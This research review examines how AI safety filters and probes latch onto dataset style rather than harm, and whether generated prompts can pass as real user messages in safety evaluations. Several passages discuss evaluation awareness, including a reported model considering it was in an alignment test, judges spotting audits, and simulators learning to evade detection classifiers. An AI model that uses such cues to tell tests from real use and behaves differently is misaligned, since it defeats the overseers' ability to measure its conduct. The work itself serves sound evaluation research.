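A source classifier identified the correct dataset out of 18 with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into parts that are often easier to interpret. With the raw activations that the main probe used, accuracy was 89.1%. The probes therefore had access to information about the source, but these figures don't show whether they used it.

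To find out whether they did, Fomin calculated a "retention" score for each feature:

retention = the smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 with all the datasets to 0.4 without one of them, its retention is 0.2. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which gave 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features. The count would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

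Removing all 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUC on held-out datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features compensated, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The result is also consistent with those 14 features never having mattered much.

In another test, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of prompt injections and fell by 34.4 on another. Removing directions that only misled the probe should have raised overall accuracy, so these seem to carry information about harm as well as source. Fomin tried seven fixes in total, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

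The gap also appeared in datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, where recognizing the dataset doesn't reveal the label. It was 12.5 points across five of these, after Fomin excluded one that was 95% malicious. Quirks within a mixed dataset can still reveal the label, for example if the harmful prompts came from one generator and the harmless ones from another.

These results are good evidence that ordinary cross-validation makes filters look better than they are. They are weaker evidence about the effect of style, because an unfamiliar dataset may also contain a new kind of attack. Part of the fall in AUC could also come from pooling results from 17 separately trained probes whose scores may not be on the same scale. The datasets included no public chat logs such as WildChat, so the experiment can't show how the probes would handle ordinary users' harmful messages.

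### Harmless text in a harmful prompt's sentence pattern

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, got closer to isolating style by changing the prompts themselves. They trained each probe on one harmful benchmark and one harmless dataset, either Alpaca or Dolly. The probes scored above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, and a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%.

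The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. In an invented example, "Write a tutorial on faking a doctor's note" might become "Write a tutorial on framing a doctor's note". A probe that had learned to detect harm should classify the second sentence as harmless.

The probes wrongly flagged most of the altered sentences, all of which were meant to be harmless. Across four benchmarks and three models, accuracy fell by 63 to 91 points, to between 8% and 37%. An accuracy of 8% means that the probe flagged 92% of the altered sentences.

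GPT-4o then reworded the harmless sentences to remove the benchmark's phrasing. The framing example might become "I'd like to put my doctor's note in a frame. How do I do that?" The table shows accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless dataset.

| Model and benchmark | Original harmful prompts | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
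| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

In the last column, rewording the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts cut Llama's false alarms from 79% to 4%, even though both wordings are supposed to mean the same thing. Harm can't explain the difference because neither wording was harmful, so the result is evidence that structure matters.

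However, the rewording probably made some sentences more natural as well as less like a benchmark. Wang and colleagues had told GPT-4o to choose harmless words that sounded or looked like the harmful ones, which can produce strange sentences.

The probes could also get almost every training example right by learning sentence patterns rather than harm, because each probe saw a benchmark's typical sentences only with the label "harmful". In the same paper, probes trained on the questions that GPT-4 wrote for Shen and colleagues, with Alpaca as the harmless set, caught only 0.4–15.2% of AdvBench. AdvBench consists of instructions, as does much of Alpaca, so these probes may likewise have learned to classify questions as harmful and instructions as harmless.

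The models did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, correctly classifying at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that knowledge. This is plausible, but the direct test used the original prompts, not the harmless versions that the probes had misclassified.

### Do filters need real messages in their training data?

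If constructed prompts lack something that real messages have, a filter trained without real messages should do worse on real ones. In *WildGuard*, removing the real-user data from the filter's training set lowered the filter's F1 score on the real messages in ToxicChat by 10.3 points, a large effect for data that supplied under 3% of the harmful prompts.

Other filters depended less on real messages. In *ExpGuard* (2026), removing real messages from the training data lowered F1 for prompts on public benchmarks from 85.7% to 84.1%, while removing human-written data lowered it to 81.3%. But public benchmarks contain many constructed prompts, so they may not show how much worse a filter trained without real messages would do on real traffic.

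Constructed data can be just as important for training a safety filter. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a filter's synthetic training data cut its F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 70.3% to 49.2%.

None of these experiments isolates style. Removing a source also removes its topics and labels, and shrinks the training set. For instance, the real prompts in WildGuard could have helped on ToxicChat because they cover similar subjects, even if their wording made no difference.

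In a study by Kumar and colleagues, harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the test prompts. Before the researchers improved the training method, models gave harmful replies to 29.7% of the test prompts in these rare categories, compared with 16.5% in the others. The rare categories may simply be harder, but a model could fail on an unfamiliar benchmark as much because of the topics as the phrasing.

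Filters often do worse on new prompts, too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks with 145 written for the study. One filter's accuracy was 64.8% on the public prompts but 24.1% on the new ones. The paper attributes the gap to the new prompts' less explicit framing. The gap could also come from differences in the prompts' content, or from developers having trained the filters on some of the public prompts.

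### Real forum posts and model-written versions

The 184 pairs of 4chan posts and model rewrites are the main evidence that a text's origin may not matter. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, researchers gave each text to nine models with nine harmless tasks, such as translating or summarizing it, and counted how many tasks produced a harmful response.

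Each model gave almost the same average number of harmful responses to the real posts and the rewrites. GPT-5.2 gave 3.27 per real post and 3.20 per rewrite, while Qwen3 gave 4.91 and 4.97. The largest gap for any model was about 0.1. Five models gave more harmful responses to the real posts, three gave more to the rewrites, and one had the same average for both.

The study reports no significant differences but doesn't name a test or give margins of error. If the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of two tasks, the 95% margin of error for 184 pairs would be about 0.29 tasks, or three percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

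The bigger problem is that only the text to be processed varied, while the user's request stayed the same. Every model received a fixed instruction, such as "Polish the given context", followed by either the post or its rewrite. A translation of an abusive post will usually be abusive whether a person or a model wrote the post.

The wording of a request can state the user's purpose or leave it open. We can't tell from the forum posts whether this difference affects refusals. The paper cautions that real requests may differ from its test in tone, length, framing and intent.

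### Changing the style and keeping the intent

A few experiments change a prompt's style while trying to keep its purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used real users' harmless prompts from ShareGPT to study probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. The original probe was trained on standard benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT prompts, matched for length.

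Devbunova had a model rewrite ShareGPT prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of the rewrites as tests. It classified almost none as tests when the rewrites kept a free format but used a formal, academic tone.

Training a probe on both casual and structured prompts in each class mostly fixed the problem, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the restructured prompts. But its test prompts came from the same four datasets as its training prompts, so it might still fail on prompts from other datasets.

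Neither probe classified any AdvBench or HarmBench prompts as tests. Devbunova cites earlier research in which probes did flag safety benchmarks, so the result may depend on the probe's training data. Her study measured only what a probe could detect in one model's activations, not whether the model answered differently.

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, measured how models' answers changed when Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote 371 artificial role-play prompts to resemble ordinary use. Across six models, refusals rose by an average of 12.8 percentage points and deceptive answers fell by 25.5. The effect on refusals ranged from an increase of 22.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro to a small, statistically insignificant fall for Claude 4.1 Opus.

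The rewriting sometimes changed the task as well. In one example, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague. In the rewrite, an employee wants advice on doing so. A model might reasonably act out the first and refuse the second. The rewrites also weren't very realistic by the researchers' own measure, since a probe classified only 26.4% of them as ordinary use, up from 14.8% before rewriting.

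In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) started with constructed requests for help with research misconduct, such as leaving out facts that readers need. Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote the requests to change one feature at a time, and another model checked that that feature had changed and other important ones had not. The researchers then gave the original and rewritten requests to eight models.

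| Change | Requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the action is acceptable instead of requesting it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| State the facts that the text would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| State the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Give better writing as the goal instead of misleading people | 13 | 44% | 41% |

The first change had the largest effect, but it isn't purely stylistic. Someone who asks "Is it okay to leave out the failed trials?" wants a judgement, and a model can answer "no" without refusing to help. The second and third changes aren't purely stylistic either, because they add information.

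The third change, adding a motive, is still relevant because constructed prompts tend to state motives that real users might leave out. It raised refusals by 8 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 12.2), so a benchmark full of stated motives could make a model look somewhat more cautious than it would be in use. The last change had no clear effect, but 13 requests are too few to rule one out.

Wording also affected refusals much more than recognition of misconduct. When asked directly, the eight models identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct, but they refused only 33% when asked to carry them out. For the most overt requests, the figures were 98% and 85%. A model can therefore comply with a covert request that it would identify as misconduct if asked.

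The best evidence that style alone has a causal effect comes from probes, whose output changed with sentence structure and format when the meaning was supposed to stay the same. Slang and misspellings can raise or lower chatbots' refusal rates, and Golchin and Wetter found that refusals fell when they removed triggering cues. Stating a motive also has a causal effect, but it changes the information in the request as well as its style. All of these chatbot experiments altered constructed prompts. Nobody appears to have rewritten real users' harmful requests in a benchmark's style, kept their meaning fixed and compared how models or filters responded.

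## Can generated prompts be made to pass as real ones?

A generated prompt can often pass as real when a reader sees it alone. Whole conversations are usually harder to fake, and a set of prompts can differ greatly from real users' messages even if every prompt looks convincing. Nearly all the evidence comes from harmless or mildly sensitive conversations. Nobody appears to have tested whether generated harmful requests can pass as real ones.

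Realism matters for testing because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### Telling a model to write like a user

The simplest method is to ask a chat model to write briefly and casually and to make a few typos. Naous and colleagues gave several models instructions like these, after testing which version best matched WildChat. Pangram still detected the resulting messages easily.

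Instructions work better when they set specific limits. In *SimulatorArena*, GPT-4o imitated 107 crowdworkers who had used chatbots for maths tutoring or for help with writing a document. Some versions of its instructions included a permitted range of message lengths, a profile of the person's habits, or both. GPT-4o also judged the imitations by trying to pick the real user's conversation from a pair. The table shows how far its accuracy was, in percentage points, from the 50% expected from guessing, so a lower number means a better imitation.

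| Instructions to the simulator | Words per message, maths | Distance from guessing, maths | Words per message, documents | Distance from guessing, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think first, then write as the user | 89.5 | 12.8 | 123.9 | 38.0 |
| With a length range | 21.4 | 12.1 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| With a writing-style profile | 51.4 | 22.6 | 83.4 | 40.6 |
| With a length range and writing style | 18.3 | 5.1 | 27.4 | 13.6 |
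| With a length range and interaction style | 18.2 | 11.3 | 28.8 | 6.8 |
| Real participants | 15.5 | – | 32.6 | – |

For documents, setting a length range removed most of the gap, while a profile of the person's writing style without a length range didn't help. Some habits, particularly grammar mistakes and sentence fragments, stayed hard to imitate even with a profile. The length ranges and profiles came from the conversation that GPT-4o was imitating. Someone who wants to generate a new harmful request has no such conversation to measure and would have to borrow another user's habits.

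The maths results also raise doubts about the judge. Without a length limit, the simulated messages were almost six times as long as the real ones, yet GPT-4o's accuracy was only 12.8 points from guessing. A program that counted words would probably have done much better. A score near 50% can therefore result from a poor judge rather than a good imitation.

Safety researchers often have priorities other than realism when they generate prompts. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used a model to write harmful prompts based on a database of documented AI incidents, then vary the wording while keeping the harmful intent. Automated checks confirmed that each prompt was on topic, had a reliable label and met a quality threshold. The final selection favoured prompts that were difficult, separated strong models from weak ones, and were far in embedding space from each other and from older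 benchmarks.

None of those selection scores measures similarity to real users' messages. A prompt can differ from the old benchmarks without being any more like WildChat, and choosing difficult prompts could make the set less typical if most real harmful requests are easy to refuse. Two people checked 200 of the safety prompts by hand, but they checked whether the prompts were valid test items, not whether a user might have sent them.

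Adding "write casually and keep it short" to this process might shorten the prompts and remove some stock phrases, but it wouldn't specify what a real user would leave out. For example, "can you write me a fake doctor's note so I can deceive my boss lol" is short and casual but still states the user's purpose, as a benchmark prompt would.

### Learning from real prompts

Real examples can convey habits that are hard to put into instructions. For *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* (2026), researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program took the first user message from many WildChat conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a brief description of each one. They used the resulting pairs of descriptions and messages in two ways:

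- **Examples in context.** They showed a model many pairs, followed by a new description, and had it write the matching message.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained a model further on the pairs, so that it learned to turn a description into a message.

The researchers mostly used *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to act as helpful assistants. They gave Llama 3.1 405B examples in context, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 pairs and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000.

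To test the generators, Claude Opus 4.5 was given a real prompt and a generated one with the same description, and asked to choose the real one. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. The test used 100 WildChat prompts that the generators had not seen. The shared description controls the content more closely than in the 998 pairs from Jeong and colleagues, where the predicted message could ask for something different.

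All three generators based on base models did substantially better than Haiku, even when Haiku also had many real examples to copy. Assistant training is a likely reason, because it teaches a model to write complete, tidy and polite text. The comparison doesn't prove this, since the models also differ in size and come from different companies.

The fine-tuned models followed the descriptions more reliably than the model that only had examples in its context. When the researchers tried descriptions of 45 coding requests that one of them had sent to Claude Code, every generator's output became less realistic and less accurate. DeepSeek performed best, but 45 requests from one person are too few to rank the generators with confidence. The result suggests that a generator trained on ordinary chat may also fail to imitate harmful requests, especially if its training data contain few of them.

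The descriptions leave out a lot of detail. One describes a request for discussion questions on a culturally specific topic in a language other than English, while the real message began "Make questions in tagalog about padrino system". A generator given only the description has to invent the language and the topic, so it may write a prompt that sounds real but makes a different request.

A safety test usually needs a particular request, which calls for a more detailed description of the user's goal. But Naous and colleagues found that a simulator given every detail of the goal simply repeated it.

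### Training on the user's side of conversations

UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained from a base version of Llama 3, can write both a user's first message and the later ones. The model's input is what Microsoft calls a "task intent", a general statement of what the user wants. To create the training data, GPT-4o summarised the user's aim in each WildChat conversation. The model learned to predict every user message from that summary and the conversation so far, and also to predict when the user would stop. The training set contained 343,951 conversations.

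This fixed several problems that instructions had not. UserLM-8b's opening messages were as varied in vocabulary as real ones, scoring 94.6% on the researchers' measure, compared with 94.0% for real users and 74.4% for GPT-4o. It was also much better at predicting when a conversation would end, with an F1 score of 63.5. The assistants instructed to act as users scored at most 15.3 because they rarely stopped.

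The more realistic simulated user also seemed to make tasks harder. As the chatbot, GPT-4o averaged 74.6% on 65 maths and programming tasks when GPT-4o simulated the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Realistic wording may explain only part of that drop. UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't in the original task, such as a particular name for a function, at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o.

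Gul and colleagues tried to keep the natural wording while making the simulator stick to its task. They trained a new model, UserLM-2.0, to imitate users in the same way, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts at a task. The reward was higher if the simulated user mentioned everything the real user had wanted, ended the conversation at the right time, and wrote messages that a source classifier labelled as real.

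A fixed classifier didn't work because, within 75 training steps, the simulator learned to get past it by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Gul and colleagues solved this by retraining the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations and some of its older ones. They also tried a language model as the judge.

The table gives the messages' average human-likeness scores out of 100, first from Pangram and then from a new classifier trained to recognise that simulator. The last column counts conversations that scored at least 50 on either of these or on a third, more general classifier.

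| How the simulator learned | Pangram | Its own classifier | Passed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.7 | 25.3 | 68.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for realism | 34.4 | 6.6 | 42.0% |
| Reward from a fixed classifier | 10.1 | 0.8 | 11.3% |
| Reward from a model judge's rating | 13.1 | 1.0 | 14.0% |
| Reward from a model judge's choice between two | 23.1 | 1.0 | 24.5% |
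| Reward from a regularly retrained classifier (UserLM-2.0) | 59.2 | 9.4 | 71.8% |
| Real users | 85.1 | 96.4 | 100% |

Rewarding realism with a fixed classifier or a model judge made the messages easier to detect than not rewarding it. UserLM-2.0 did best on Pangram, but the final column is lenient because a conversation needs to pass only one of three tests. UserLM-2.0's own classifier detected its messages more easily than those from the version trained only to imitate users, so the extra training seems to have introduced new patterns that Pangram didn't detect.

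UserLM-2.0 was still wordier than real users, with a median of 59 words to convey each part of a request, compared with 34. But it was good at spreading information over several messages. Real users revealed about 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while two ordinary chat models playing users revealed 70–77%.

The researchers who built the Petri generators also tried training a generator against a classifier, but the training was unstable and they soon gave up. They started both models from an assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B and updated both after every batch. Gul and colleagues got a better result, possibly because they began with a model that already imitated users or because they retrained the classifier less often.

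Neither UserLM model is ready to use for generating harmful prompts. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 on the non-toxic part of WildChat, so it had little chance to learn how people word the requests that moderation tools flag. Training on the flagged conversations could help, but it would also teach the model what the tools happened to catch.

Combining simulators is another option, but the mixtures Mehri and colleagues tried produced only small gains. For example, adding UserLM-8b to Gemini 3.1 Pro helped slightly on writing tasks but not on coding. A mixture can dilute one model's habits, such as thanking the chatbot too often, but it can't add a behaviour that neither model produces.

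### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

Petri is an open-source tool for auditing AI models. One model, the auditor, plays the user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another, the target. The researchers let the auditor call the Llama 405B generator. The auditor described the message it wanted, received one or more drafts and sent one of them to the target.

They tested this on five scenarios about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited Claude Sonnet 4 ten times per scenario, with up to 30 turns per audit. For comparison, they also ran Petri in its standard form, with a filter for unrealistic messages, and with a file of real WildChat prompts that the auditor could consult.

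In each comparison, a judge (another copy of Sonnet 4.5) saw an audit beside a real WildChat conversation and had to identify the audit. The real conversations came from a set of 25 in which users were in strange or vulnerable situations, which made them more comparable to the audits. The "realism win rate" is the share of comparisons in which the judge mistook the audit for the real conversation.

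When the judge saw only the first message, the generator raised the average win rate from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. It did not improve the win rate for whole conversations.

The judge wrote out its reasoning, so the researchers looked for the clues it mentioned when it correctly identified an audit. A separate model counted how often each clue appeared.

| Clue | What the judge objected to | With the generator |
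|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic user behaviour | Clear, detailed writing from someone supposedly in crisis | Fell from 21% to 7% |
| Tidy narrative | A crisis that developed too neatly, or a user who tested the chatbot's reasoning step by step | Stayed high |
| Harmful subject matter | A sensitive scenario that looked like a test, such as a possible mental health crisis | Stayed high |

The generator apparently fixed the problem it was designed to fix, but the judge could still use the other clues. The tool's design may be part of the reason. Its examples were all first messages, and its input was a description rather than the conversation so far, so it could write a convincing opening but had no direct way to react to the target's last reply. UserLM-8b does read the conversation, but the researchers didn't test it with Petri.

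When the judge wrongly identified a real WildChat conversation as the audit, it still often mentioned the harmful subject matter, but rarely a tidy narrative or unrealistic behaviour. The subject matter led the judge to mistake real conversations for audits. Rewording a generated prompt can't remove that clue, and removing the harmful subject would defeat the purpose of the test.

A model that has learned that harmful content is more common in tests than in real conversations can reasonably treat it as a sign of a test, even when the prompt is copied word for word from a real user. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a safety test, every test involves something harmful, and 1% of real conversations do too. Tests would then make up about 9% of conversations with harmful content, compared with 0.1% of all conversations.

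The improvement in first messages is probably not due to chance. Even if each of the 50 audits counted as a single yes-or-no result, a rise from 23% to 47% would be about 2.6 standard errors. But the audits covered only five sycophancy scenarios, and requests for help with fraud or hacking might give different results. With just 25 real conversations for comparison, a few unusual ones could also affect the results. The judge's explanations may leave out what influenced its choice, so the counts are only a rough guide to why it recognised the audits.

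### People and models as judges

People had trouble recognising simulated users in coding sessions. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, rebuilt 109 programming tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. A simulated user followed each new agent's progress and decided when to ask the agent a question, correct it or say nothing. Four people compared 156 pairs of real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements. The 95% confidence interval was 40.5% to 51.6%, so the result is consistent with guessing.

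The result is also consistent with people being right almost 60% of the time. The interval would be wider if it accounted for the judgements coming from just four people and 52 tasks.

Each session also opened with the real user's own request, and the simulator's instructions drew on that user's later messages. The test therefore shows that a model can adapt a real person's messages to a new situation without readers noticing, but it is weaker evidence on whether a model can invent a convincing user from scratch.

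In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested the same simulator design more closely. They had a model rate how similar each simulated reply was, in content and style, to what the real user said at that point in the recorded session. The *SWE-Together* design scored 51.3 out of 100, and their own simulator, which tracks what the user wants and why, scored 53.2. A reply with a low score can still be realistic, since the same person could reasonably have said something else.

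They also replayed sessions with new agents and checked the simulated user's behaviour for mistakes. In 96% of replays, the *SWE-Together* design let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. Kim and colleagues' simulator did this in under 6% of replays, but in 52% it asked for work that the real user had never requested. A reader has little reason to doubt a simulated user's "ok, continue", even if the real developer would have objected.

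The people being imitated could judge the likeness better than strangers. Sixteen developers supplied their own sessions and read simulated replies in their style. They marked 49% of the replies "Sounds like me", 38% "Partly" and 13% "Not like me". Five found their simulated user too formal or wordy, and three thought it kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

Model judges and people can also disagree about how much a simulator has improved. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to produce replies that a language model would mistake for a particular user's. The judge saw a real reply and a generated one and gave a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated reply seems to be). The reward was

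reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

Scores above 5 earned nothing extra because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The midpoint is 4, so the formula still gives a small bonus for seeming slightly more human than the real person.

A different model then rated the finished simulator's chat replies far more human than those of the alternatives. The difference was smaller in a forced-choice test with 360 people. They chose the trained simulator's chat replies over the real ones 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a version that had only imitated users. On Reddit comments, the figures were 50% and 41%.

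A result of 57% means that people found the generated replies slightly more convincing than real ones, perhaps because real people sometimes write things that seem out of character. If the goal is realism, this is no better than a result of 50%.

Different tests could explain why this success seems to conflict with Gul and colleagues' finding that rewards from a model judge made simulated users easier to detect. Wang and colleagues asked whether readers could pick out one generated reply, while Gul and colleagues used classifiers trained on thousands of examples. A simulator can pass the first test and fail the second, as Veyret and colleagues found with customer-service chats.

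### Why fooling a reader is not enough

In a forced-choice test, readers judge one pair of prompts at a time, so the test can't detect repetition across a set. If a generator produced the same realistic request for a doctor's note 500 times, each copy could fool a reader who saw only that one, but the set wouldn't represent the variety of what users send.

The average result can also hide differences that are visible in a single pair. Suppose a judge scores how human each prompt seems on a scale from 1 to 10. Half of the real prompts score 9 because they are full of typos, and the other half score 1 because they are written formally. Every generated prompt scores 5. Generated prompts then win exactly half of their comparisons with real ones, as if the two were indistinguishable, but a rule that labels every 5 as generated would never be wrong.

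To show that two distributions match, researchers would need to know that no possible classifier could separate them. For equal numbers of real and generated prompts, the best possible accuracy is

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0 only if they are identical. If one reader or classifier does no better than guessing, TV may still be above 0, because another might be more accurate. UserLM-2.0, for example, evaded Pangram far better than it evaded its own classifier.

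Small differences are especially easy to miss. Suppose that 5% of real users paste in a long document, and that the generator never does but is otherwise perfect. The total variation distance is then 0.05, so even the best possible judge would be right only 52.5% of the time. A test with 312 judgements would probably miss the difference, because the accuracy of random guessing in a test of that size has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.
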